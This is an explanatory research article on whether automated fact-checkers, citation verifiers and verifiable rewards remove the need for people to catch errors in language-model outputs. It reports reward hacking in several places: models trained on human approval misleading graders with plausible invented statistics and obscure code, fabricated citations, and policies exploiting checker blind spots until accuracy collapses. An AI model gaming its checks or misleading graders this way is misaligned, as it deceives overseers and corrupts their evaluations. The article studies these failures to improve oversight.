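# Do Automated Fact-Checkers and Citation Verifiers Remove the Need for Evaluators to Detect Errors?

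## What automated checks are meant to replace

Automated fact-checkers and citation verifiers are programs that grade text written by language models. A fact-checker splits an answer into statements and searches for evidence on each one. A citation verifier opens the sources an answer cites and checks whether they support the statements they are cited for. Researchers built both to measure how accurate models are, and some now also use them in training, where the model learns to raise the scores they give. Human graders did this work before, but they can mark down only the errors they notice. It is an open question whether the programs remove this limit or also miss certain kinds of errors.

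### Training on human ratings

After a language model learns to predict text, developers train it on how to answer. The standard method has been reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate sample answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgments. The language model, called the policy during this training, then writes many answers, the reward model scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring kinds of answers more likely.

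This loop checks an answer against the facts only if the rater does. If a rater mistakes a wrong drug dose for the right one, the answer gets the same rating as a correct one, and probably a higher rating than an honest "I don't know". The reward model then learns to score similar answers highly, and the policy is not penalized for the error. Invented references are perhaps the clearest example. Naboulsi argues in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) that, to a grader who never looks it up, an invented reference supports an answer as much as a genuine one.

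Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to observe this with real people. They distinguish three rewards. The oracle reward reflects what developers want, here a correct answer. The human reward is the rating a person gives in limited time, and the training reward is an inexpensive automatic substitute for that rating. A policy can raise its training reward while its oracle reward stays flat or falls, which researchers call reward hacking.

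The researchers used two tasks. In the first, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long passage (about 5,000 tokens, or word pieces, on average) and argued for its choice. They trained it once against a reward model fitted to human judgements of this task, and once against one fitted to votes from ChatBot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. In the second task, a coding model wrote Python programs. A pilot study had shown that human graders typically tried two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest of each problem's tests, which averaged 34. Afterwards, 35 hired readers and 10 students with Python experience graded outputs from before and after training, on 250 questions per task, without knowing which model had produced them. Readers had three minutes per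 answer and programmers had ten, and both earned more for correct verdicts.

Correctness barely moved in any of the three settings. Approval rose, and so did the graders' false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that they accepted as right:

| Setting | Change in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model from ChatBot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
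| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The graders put slightly more effort into checking programs from the trained model, spending 558 seconds against 540 and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's arguments were more consistent, its made-up statistics were more plausible, and its code was harder to read. One faulty program passed all four tests a grader wrote for it but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. When Wen and colleagues trained on the oracle reward instead, correctness improved and the graders accepted wrong answers far less often.

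Later work casts serious doubt on the reading half of this study. In the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model never saw the passage, and that the software had cut the policy's copy so short that 86 to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. When they repeated the ChatBot Arena version with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy went from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. They did not repeat the human grading, the task-specific version or the programming task, though they found that the software had also truncated about a third of the programming problems. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is a realistic feature of human evaluation.

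Chandna and colleagues still accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They doubt how much this incentive affects models trained with standard RLHF, and they have a strong case. The 35 readers could see the passage, and they accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained. But the model was trained against a grader that had no way to tell true answers from false ones. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that the mechanism exists, but poor evidence of how large the effect would be in a pipeline where the grader can see the text.

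### Grounding

One remedy is grounding, which leaves the grader unchanged but has the model answer from retrieved documents instead of from memory. In the usual arrangement, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system takes the question and returns a handful of passages, software adds them to the prompt, and the model writes its answer with a marker after each statement that points to a passage. In some systems, the model writes the answer first, and a search then finds sources to attach. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that a citation added afterward cannot reflect how the model arrived at the statement.

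Grounding can prevent some errors, since a model with the right page in its prompt is less likely to guess. It also makes the remaining errors easier to find, because a reader knows where to look. Someone still has to check, though, and the presence of a citation doesn't show which sentences need checking. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) examined biographies from the search engine Perplexity and found that 36.0% of supported sentences had a citation, as did 37.6% of unsupported ones.

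### The fact-checking pipeline

A second remedy is to automate the search for errors. The basic procedure has hardly changed since 2023. A program splits the answer into atomic claims (short statements that can be checked one at a time), retrieves evidence for each, has a language model judge whether the evidence supports the claim, and counts the supported claims. If S of an answer's T claims are supported, its factual precision is P = S/T. A language model used as a judge is called an LLM judge, and any program or model that grades outputs automatically is a checker.

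FActScore was the first of three main versions. Min and colleagues checked biographies against Wikipedia, claim by claim, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. People did the checking first, at about $4 per biography, with an average of 26 to 41 claims in each. ChatGPT scored 58.3% and Perplexity 71.5%. An automatic estimator then came within two points of the human score for each system, but only with the right variant for that system. These scores are averages, so wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can cancel out. Min and colleagues also state that the score assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. They judged these assumptions reasonable for biographies checked against Wikipedia and ruled the method out for nuanced, open-ended or debatable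 matters.

SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) extended the method beyond biographies by replacing Wikipedia with live Google searches. It also added steps after the splitting to rewrite vague claims so that each stands alone and to discard irrelevant ones. According to *HalluLens* (2025), SAFE used GPT-3.5 as its language model, and its score, F1@K, reflected how much an answer covers as well as how precise it is.

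Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that SAFE split text indiscriminately, producing claims such as "3.2 is a number" and "I am 1000% better", and that its relevance step discarded checkable claims. Their alternative, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, which they define as descriptions of a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. This excludes advice, fiction and opinion before checking starts. The extractor reads each sentence with its neighbours so that it can replace pronouns such as "he" with names. Each claim then serves as a search query, and the judge receives titles, links and snippets from up to ten results.

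The judge could in principle label a claim supported, contradicted or inconclusive. Song and colleagues merged the last two into "unsupported" because human annotators had found only 9 contradicted claims among 320. So a true claim that no search result mentions gets the same score as a false one.

Precision (P) alone favours answers that make few claims. F1@K corrects for this by adding a recall term, R = min(1, S/K), where S is the number of supported claims and K is the number needed for full recall. The score is the harmonic mean of P and R. If K = 20, an answer with 15 claims, 12 of them supported, has P = 0.8 and R = 0.6, for a score of 0.69. An answer with a single claim, which is supported, has P = 1 and R = 0.05, for a score of about 0.10.

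Relevance is harder to fix. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, object that all three metrics credit a supported claim whether or not it bears on the question. SAFE included a relevance step to address this, but Song and colleagues dropped it. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) nonetheless uses VeriScore as its main metric, with GPT-5 as the language model. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, made VeriScore fast enough to serve as a training reward by running its steps in parallel, which cut the time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds.

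### The four levels of a citation check

The fact-checking pipeline finds its own evidence and does not use the answer's citations. A citation check starts from the cited source and can stop at any of four levels.

A citation check can test *existence* (whether there is such a source), *relevance* (whether the source is on the topic of the statement) and *support* (whether it backs the statement). Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, run these three tests in order on research reports with web links. A parser that needs no language model pairs each sentence with its citation. A citation at the end of a passage also covers the uncited sentences before it. The first test is whether the link opens, so a genuine article behind a paywall fails. In the second, an LLM judge compares the sentence with up to 5,000 characters of the page and decides whether both concern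 the same topic. In the third, a judge checks the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence and awards 1 if the page supports them, or 0 if the page contradicts them, omits them or leaves them uncertain. Onweller and colleagues tuned this last judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand.

A claim counts as supported if it agrees with the cited source, but the source may be wrong. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found no benchmark that covers every step from claim to citation to passage to the reliability of the source.

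*Faithfulness*, the fourth level, is whether the model relied on the source for the statement. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the source was among the retrieved documents, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. In their example, a model states that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that confirms it. The model may have taken this from the document, or it may have produced the statement from its training and then attached the closest match. Wallat and colleagues call the second case post-rationalization. The answer is identical in both cases, so reading it cannot show which one occurred.

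To test what a citation rests on, an experimenter has to intervene. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, describe a model that named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They copied four words of that answer into another retrieved passage, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the Ledger article was still available. This suggests that the matching words led the model to switch citations, but it does not establish what the first citation rested on.

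### Verifiable rewards

The third remedy restricts training to questions whose answers a program can check. A verifiable reward is one that a program computes by checking the output against an answer key, a test suite or a proof checker. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), where a verification function replaces the reward model in the RLHF loop and gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and zero otherwise. Training then raises the average reward, usually minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the domains that suit this method: mathematics, code with unit tests, formal logic, factual questions with a database entry, and games with a winner.

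Take the problem "Three pencils cost 2 dollars; what do 18 cost?", with 12 in the answer key and a program that compares digits. The policy makes four attempts:

| Attempt | Final answer | Reward | Reward minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 ÷ 3 = 6, and 6 × 2 = 12 | 12 | 1 | +0.5 |
| 18 × 3 ÷ 2 = 27 | 27 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 18 − 3 × 2 = 12 | 12 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Six lots of two dollars | twelve | 0 | −0.5 |

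A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), uses the last column to make the first and third attempts more likely and the other two less likely. There is no rater to persuade, so an eloquent defence of 27 would earn no reward. The third attempt reaches the right number through nonsensical reasoning, and the fourth is correct but in a form the program cannot read. A stricter or more flexible program would treat them differently.

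*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* counts the absence of reward-model error as the main advantage of automated checks and names one remaining failure, an output that passes the check without being correct. The programming task in the study by Wen and colleagues is an example, since both its rewards came from running tests. Training on the two simplest tests produced code that fooled people, and training on the full suite did so far less. People working without a time limit had written that suite beforehand and had also settled the right answers to the reading questions.

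Long answers do not fit this scheme. Chen and colleagues note that no deterministic method can accurately verify a page of free text, and that human checking is slow and expensive. Developers who want to train for factual accuracy therefore return to the fact-checking pipeline and its LLM judge.

### One answer, three evaluators

In an invented example, someone asks a model about a town's Velm Bridge. The model replies: "The Velm Bridge opened in 1934 and cost 2.1 million crowns [1]. It halved the ferry's traffic within a year. It was the best investment the town ever made." The citation leads to the town museum's page, which confirms the year but puts the cost at 1.2 million. The ferry claim is true, but only a paper archive records it.

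| Statement | Rater with three minutes | Fact-checker | Citation checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened in 1934 (true) | Accepts it | Supported | Rejects the whole sentence because of the cost |
| Cost 2.1 million (false) | Catches it only by opening the link or knowing the figure | Unsupported, unless a search result repeats the mistake | Catches it at the level of support |
| Halved the ferry's traffic (true) | Probably accepts it | Unsupported, for lack of evidence | No citation, so no check |
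| Best investment ever (opinion) | May find it overblown | FActScore counts it as unsupported; VeriScore leaves it out | No citation, so no check |

The answer's precision is 1/4 if every claim is counted and 1/3 if the opinion is left out. If a careless travel blog repeats the figure of 2.1 million and the judge relies on it, the second score doubles to 2/3. If the museum's own page had the cost wrong, the citation would pass the checks for existence, relevance and support, and a conscientious rater who opened the page would be reassured. None of the three evaluators can tell whether the model took the year from the page or from memory. A verifiable reward for the question "In what year did the bridge open?" would give full credit for 1934 without checking the cost.

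We can follow the false cost through each remedy by asking whether anyone needs to notice the error and, if so, whether that is a person or a model acting as judge, at what stage, and how often. The check can happen before training, when somebody writes an answer key or compares a judge's verdicts with human ones; during training, when something grades each output; or after release, when a reader opens the link. A careful person has to write an answer key only once per question, and it can then be used to grade any number of attempts, whereas a reader who relies on links has to open them for every answer.

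## Theory: which errors of a checker matter, and where people still decide

### Can a policy hack a verifiable reward?

Researchers disagree about how much protection an automatic check gives. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) says that verifiable rewards effectively eliminate reward hacking, since a model cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) calls an exact match with a known answer an "unhackable" reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, argues instead that every checker is a proxy for what developers want and makes errors of its own.

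The two camps agree more than this suggests. Srivastava and Aggarwal concede that a policy will exploit any gaps in a test suite. They also restrict their claim to deterministic checks, and they expect a sufficiently capable policy to break any fixed checker that is itself a trained model. Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% of the answers that mathematics checkers accept are correct. These checkers usually err by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct.

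The real disagreement is whether passing the check means the task was done. A policy can write a program that passes every test but fails on an untested input, without tricking the compiler. Formal proof has the same weakness, because the proof checker Lean certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five collections of formal problems that produced 4,833 findings, including vacuous statements that inflate scores and unprovable ones that lower them.

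It is therefore fair to call exact match "unhackable" when a question has one short answer and the key is correct, but the word overstates how secure test suites are. The optimistic claim doesn't cover fact-checkers and citation judges, because a language model gives the verdict. Their usefulness depends on which errors they make and how training responds to those errors.

### Random errors

Let p be the checker's false-positive rate and n its false-negative rate, the probability that it rejects a right answer. Suppose the policy answers correctly with probability a. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 with probability 1 − n, and a wrong one with probability p, so the expected reward is

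a(1 − n) + (1 − a)p = p + (1 − p − n)a.

The first term, p, is the same for every answer, so it disappears when the training algorithm subtracts the group average. The remaining factor, J = 1 − p − n, is known in statistics as Youden's index. It is the fraction of a real improvement in accuracy that shows up in the reward. With p = 0.2 and n = 0.1, J is 0.7, so if accuracy rises by 0.10, from 50% to 60%, the expected reward rises by 0.07, from 0.55 to 0.62.

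Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how this plays out over time under GRPO. If b is the probability of a bad answer, then

db/dt = −η (J/σ) b²(1 − b)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J sets the direction. If J is above zero, bad answers die out. If J is zero, the policy drifts, and if J is negative, the policy unlearns what it knew. For the checker with p = 0.2 and n = 0.1, J/σ is about 1.41 when half the answers are bad, against 2 for a perfect checker, so the policy learns at roughly 70% of full speed. Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors change the rate of learning but not its fate. (A policy that never gets a question right stays where it is, since b = 1 makes the right-hand side zero.)

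Real checkers look tolerable by this standard. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Gupta and Joshi report no false positives and 10.4% false negatives for a rule-based checker, and 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives for an LLM judge. J is therefore about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the judge. A model should learn from either, though more slowly from the judge.

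Rad and colleagues' reassuring result assumes unlimited training and no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Gupta and Joshi note that random errors also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or such a penalty applies. More importantly, the derivation assumes that p and n stay the same whatever an answer contains.

### The case for looking everything up

J also helps explain the best argument for automation. A rater who never opens a reference accepts real and invented ones alike, so p = 1, n = 0 and J = 0. Hiring more raters with the same habit would leave J at 0. A program that looks up every reference could bring J close to 1 for invented references.

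People could do the same, but not at the scale of training. A small experiment may run for 500 steps with 256 answers each, or 128,000 answers. If each answer were a biography, human checking would cost about $512,000 at the $4 per biography that Min and colleagues paid, and training would have to stop at every step while people searched. The accelerated VeriScore takes under five seconds per answer. A program's faults are also easier to correct, because a developer's fix applies to all later answers, whereas a rater has to stay attentive each time.

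Srivastava and Aggarwal model human errors as random noise, which averages out as the number of ratings grows. They model an AI evaluator's errors as a bias, such as a preference for long or confident answers, which more data cannot remove. They are right about the AI evaluator, but people can be biased too. A rater who never opens a reference makes systematic errors, and the readers in the study by Wen and colleagues accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained, which random noise would not explain. Whether a person or a machine makes an error matters less than whether the error depends on something the policy can change.

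### Errors the policy can find

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, formally define random and systematic errors. Errors are random if the chance of a mistaken verdict depends on nothing about the question or answer except whether the answer is right. Otherwise they are systematic. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the model being trained can produce whatever triggers it often enough for training to reinforce that behavior.

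A small invented model shows why this matters. Keep p = 0.2 and n = 0.1, but let one kind of wrong answer, the trick, always pass. At the start half of all answers are correct and one in a thousand is a trick. Correct answers then earn 0.9 on average, ordinary wrong answers 0.2 and tricks 1. Let each kind of answer spread at a rate equal to its own reward minus the average reward, a rule that biologists use for natural selection and that Rad and colleagues apply to training:

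| Training time (arbitrary units) | Correct | Ordinary wrong | Trick | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.55 |
| 10 | 99.4% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.90 |
| 40 | 90.2% | 0.0% | 9.8% | 0.91 |
| 60 | 55.3% | 0.0% | 44.7% | 0.94 |
| 80 | 14.4% | 0.0% | 85.6% | 0.99 |

At first training seems to go very well. Then accuracy collapses, and the reward keeps rising throughout. An audit before training would have been little use, because the trick raises the overall false-positive rate only from 20% to 20.2%. J starts at 0.70 and predicts steady learning. But J is an average over the wrong answers that the policy currently gives, and training changes which ones those are. By time 10, 89% of the remaining wrong answers pass, and J has fallen to about 0.01. A rarer trick only takes longer to win: starting at one in ten thousand instead of one in a thousand delays the collapse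 by about 23 units. (GRPO's own equation holds rare answers back more strongly, so the timings should not be taken literally.)

The trick wins here because the checker sometimes rejects correct answers and never rejects the trick. If the checker accepted every correct answer, the two would earn the same. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyze that case. They call an accepted wrong answer a hack, and they take into account that all of a model's answers depend on the same parameters, so that reinforcing one kind also shifts the others. Let G, H and N stand for correct answers, hacks and rejected answers, let s be the average direction in which the parameters must move to make a group more likely, and let q be the share of hacks among accepted answers. That share grows exactly when

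(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The term on the left measures whether the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. It can be negative, in which case ordinary learning works against the hacks. The term on the right is never negative and tends to grow with q, so hacks can reinforce themselves. In Moya and colleagues' simulations, accuracy kept rising when hacks began as 10% of accepted answers, rose and then fell when they began as 30%, and fell throughout when they began as 50%.

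A trick that fools the checker doesn't corrupt the reward if it is so rare that the policy never comes across it. Among 128,000 answers, a trick with a frequency of one in a thousand should appear about 128 times, but one with a frequency of one in a million has only a 12% chance of appearing. Egashira and colleagues planted such errors in a checker and found that rare triggers faded away if they tended to occur in worse-than-average answers and spread if they tended to occur in better ones. They also saw training collapse completely even when the initial false-positive rate was very low. An error rate measured before training, whether high or low, is therefore weak evidence of whether the checker's errors will harm training.

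### Why the training logs are not enough

Moya and colleagues prove that developers cannot, in general, detect accepted errors by watching training closely. Suppose the developers record every prompt, answer, verdict and parameter update. Compare a case in which all accepted answers are right with one in which some are wrong but the checker gives the same verdicts. Training depends only on the verdicts, so it runs the same way in both cases and leaves the same records. Any alarm computed from those records therefore goes off equally often in both cases. For similar reasons, no correction computed from them can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing right answers.

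The proof assumes that the checker's verdicts are the only information anyone has about correctness, which is rarely true. A developer who sees that every answer has become the same stock phrase can tell that something is wrong. But then a person has detected the error, using knowledge the checker did not have.

In one experiment, auditing a quarter of the answers that a flawed checker accepted provided enough outside knowledge to train a mostly accurate model. Moya and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite strings of digits, using a checker that looked only at the last two digits. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers also audited a quarter of the accepted answers during training, and used the results to steer the model away from wrong answers that pass the checker, 95.2% were correct.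 The rules of the task settled every audit, so nobody had to use judgment, as people would if they audited a quarter of all research reports.

### Would several checkers cover each other's gaps?

More checkers might supply the outside knowledge. If three checkers each accept 20% of wrong answers and err independently, all three accept a given wrong answer only 0.8% of the time.

They do not err independently. Gupta and Joshi repeat a striking figure, that nine frontier judges carry about two effective votes, which comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Kohli gave nine models from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. This is close to what a citation judge does when it compares a claim with a source. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. For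 k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of effective votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Kohli measured a correlation of φ = 0.391 among the nine judges, which makes them equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of pairs and the best single judge on 71.8%. The best judge beat the panel on two other datasets. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, where independent judges would have produced fewer than one such case.

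Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings, since Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree. But the pattern also appears on a task where one answer is known to be better. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had newer models choose the better of two answers in 400 such pairs from the benchmark RewardBench:

| Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Majority correct |
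|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| Those six and five small open models | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The trio has the most accurate majority despite having the fewest effective votes. Effective votes measure how much the judges' agreement adds to one judge's verdict, and they do not predict accuracy. The best judge is the right choice for a single good verdict, but catching its mistakes requires another judge that makes different ones. A weak model can be more useful for this than another strong one, since the errors of frontier and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07.

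In training, shared errors probably matter more than these averages suggest. A policy that needs approval from a majority of the panel gains nothing from fooling only one judge, so it can benefit only from errors that most judges share. Adding a judge unlike the others should remove some of these errors, but not all. This is an inference, since neither Kohli nor Hossain and colleagues trained a policy against a panel.

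### Four places where human judgement enters

To judge how far checkers free developers from relying on people, it helps to separate four jobs that people do: noticing the errors in each answer, labelling the data behind the checker, specifying what counts as correct, and choosing which sources to trust. This division is our own analysis, not a finding from the literature.

Automated checkers largely take over detecting errors in individual answers, so no person has to read all 128,000 answers in a training run. The result proved by Moya and colleagues implies that people are still needed for audits, but auditing a sample may be enough.

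Checkers can be built with less labelling, but they still need some. Onweller and colleagues tuned their citation judge on 50 to 100 verdicts, and Hossain and colleagues used 100 labelled pairs to choose a voting rule for a panel. Cui and colleagues trained a model that scores each small step of a solution using only labels for the final result. *OpenReward* (2025) goes further and trains a reward model that can use tools on automatically synthesized data, so whoever designs the synthesis in effect decides the labels. But Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its bias can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

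The labels depend on people noticing errors. Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a large collection of human verdicts on steps in mathematical solutions, and that 11% of the reference solutions are wrong in HumanEval, a programming benchmark. An error in an answer key affects every attempt at the question, whereas a rater who misses an error in one answer misgrades only that answer.

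A checker's developers have to decide what counts as correct. Gupta and Joshi point out that if a correct answer must also be validly reasoned, accepting a lucky guess becomes a false positive. The checker's p then rises even though its code hasn't changed. VeriScore's developers made similar choices when they left out opinions and treated contradicted and unconfirmed claims alike. Gupta and Joshi therefore separate verifier errors from specification errors, and note that a better judge fixes only verifier errors. For open-ended answers, writing the specification may be most of the work, because someone has to decide what makes an essay or a piece of advice good before a judge can score it.

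The choice of sources matters most for fact-checkers. Someone decides once whether to use Wikipedia or live search results, and a ranking algorithm then selects the pages the judge sees. If no page mentions a claim, the checker rejects it whether it is true or false, so p = 0, n = 1 and J = 0. The reward then teaches the policy to leave such claims out, but not to tell true ones from false ones. If most pages repeat the same mistake, the checker accepts the mistake and rejects the truth, so p = 1, n = 1 and J = −1, and training teaches the policy the mistake. The policy has probably already learned this mistake from the same pages, so it wouldn't have to find it by luck, as it does with a rare trick.

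## Annotation studies: agreement with people, and claims nobody can settle

Researchers estimate a fact-checker's error rates p and n by running it on claims that people have already labelled and counting the mismatches. The label for an arithmetic problem comes from an answer key, but the label for a sentence about gift tax or foreign policy comes from someone who has spent a few minutes reading web pages. Annotators' ability to judge claims therefore limits how well anyone can know a fact-checker's accuracy.

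If 10% of the annotators' labels are wrong, a perfect checker would agree with only 90% of them. A checker that is right 95% of the time, and whose errors are unrelated to the annotators' errors, would agree with 86% (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86). A checker that made exactly the same mistakes as the annotators would agree with 100%. High agreement can therefore mean either that a checker is accurate or that it shares the annotators' errors.

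### How people label claims

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) describe how they produced such labels for JSFactCheckBench, a Japanese benchmark of 1,913 claims. They began with 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media, such as whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free. Two models, drawn at random from a pool of eleven, answered each question, and another model split the answers into claims. For each claim, a search collected up to ten pages from 1,397 approved web domains. These were mainly the sites of public bodies, companies and newspapers, along with sites that Japanese Wikipedia cites repeatedly. The researchers excluded two fact-checking sites so that nobody could copy a ready-made verdict.

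Three professional annotators judged every claim, taking about three minutes each, at a combined cost of about $7.50 per claim:

| Label | Claims | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 929 | 48.6% | Nobody has announced an end to the 1.1 million yen gift tax exemption in 2024 |
| Refuted | 250 | 13.1% | Calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money |
| Not enough information | 559 | 29.2% | The baseball player Ohtani was born at 21:03 on July 5, 1994 |
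| Unevaluable | 175 | 9.1% | The government should be more transparent |

The search returned nothing for only two claims in the whole benchmark, so the annotators had something to read for nearly all of the 559 unsettled claims. One annotator who found a deciding passage outvoted two who had not, so "not enough information" usually means that all three failed to find one. But the search skipped PDF files, and annotators could not use pages behind a login or follow links to other pages, so a longer search would probably settle some of these claims. The 29.2% is the share of claims that three people could not settle under these conditions, not an estimate of the share that nobody could settle.

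Two more annotators later relabelled 50 of the claims, and all the labels agreed on 94% of them. But they received the passage behind the original verdict, so the exercise tested how consistently people read evidence, not how reliably they find it. The answers to 46% of the questions can change over time, so each label holds for a stated date.

### Where the models went wrong

Niwa and colleagues tested two commercial models and four open Japanese models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on the 1,738 claims left after they removed those that couldn't be evaluated. They measured macro-F1, which averages performance over the three labels and runs from 0 to 1. The six models scored between 0.69 and 0.77 when given only the claim and the deciding passage, and between 0.46 and 0.71 when they had to find that passage among the candidate pages. The four open models' scores fell considerably, while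 the two commercial models' scores barely changed. Since a deployed fact-checker has to select its own evidence, tests that supply the right passage make weak checkers look better than they are.

All six models were also less accurate on claims that answered the question than on side remarks:

| Model | Accuracy on claims that answer the question | Accuracy on side remarks | Accuracy on all claims |
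|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 0.563 | 0.687 | 0.648 |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 0.697 | 0.754 | 0.741 |
| LLM-jp-4 | 0.710 | 0.746 | 0.741 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 0.648 | 0.725 | 0.699 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.707 | 0.747 | 0.741 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.670 | 0.770 | 0.746 |

The gap is statistically significant for Llama-3.1-Swallow, Mistral-Nemo-Ja and Sonnet 5. The mix of labels is nearly the same in both groups, so it can't explain the difference. A plausible explanation is that the questions came from misinformation, so the claims that answer them concern the points on which people had been misled. Side remarks outnumber direct answers by about 2.5 to 1, so they count for more in the average. Sonnet 5 has the best overall accuracy but is the worst of the top four models on direct answers.

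The most worrying result is that all four open models became much more likely to accept claims when the prompt included the question and the full answer. The researchers had told the models to use this text only to work out what the claim referred to. LLM-jp-4 labelled 54% of claims as supported without the added text and 93% with it, while the true share was 53%. Even if it accepted every supported claim in the second case, it must also have accepted at least 85% of the others, so its Youden's index J was at most 0.15. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 lost far less accuracy.

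During training, the policy might learn to surround its claims with text that makes a weak checker accept them. VeriScore reduces this risk because its judge receives each claim without the rest of the answer, unlike a judge that processes the whole answer at once.

### When the checker and the label disagree

A benchmark counts any disagreement with its human labels as the checker's error, but the label may be wrong. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Verifying the Verifiers*, using 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks. Each example pairs a statement with a document that may or may not support it. Four strong models judged every example. If at least one contradicted the human label, three LLM judges reviewed its reasoning for completeness, logic and faithfulness to the document. This left 344 well-argued disagreements for people to inspect. They found that the label was wrong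 in 117 cases, the example was ambiguous in 159, and the model was wrong in 68.

About 6.7% of all examples had wrong labels and 9.1% were ambiguous. Seo and colleagues warn against applying these figures to the original benchmarks, partly because they had already used a model to discard about 42% of the statements as unverifiable or ambiguous. Many of the discarded statements, such as "Employees have 52 days to accept," made no sense alone.

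Cleaning the labels changed the ranking of the nine checkers. MiniCheck, a small model built for fact-checking, fell from second to fifth, while OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. The new ranking may favor large models, because Seo and colleagues inspected a label only if a strong model disagreed with it. They never looked at cases in which the models and the label were both wrong, and their corrections could only move labels toward the strong models' verdicts. The ranking excludes the four models used to select the cases, but other large models tend to make similar errors.

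Experts also disagree about whether claims are true. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) had specialists with fact-checking experience verify claims from AI answers about politics and current events. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.83 for classifying the type of source an answer cited, 0.72 for judging whether an answer was politically neutral, and only 0.39 for judging whether a claim was true.

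Experts agreed more about neutrality than about truth. Wilde and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to how strictly people applied the standard, and only a little to different views of the facts. One claim was that "most states openly say" that the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two experts can read the same speeches and disagree about whether they amount to "most". Experts were supposed to mark a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicted it, and to mark ambiguous or legitimately disputed claims true, but they still had to decide when a contradiction was clear. For neutrality, Wilde and colleagues had written a detailed flowchart, which probably accounts for some of the higher agreement.

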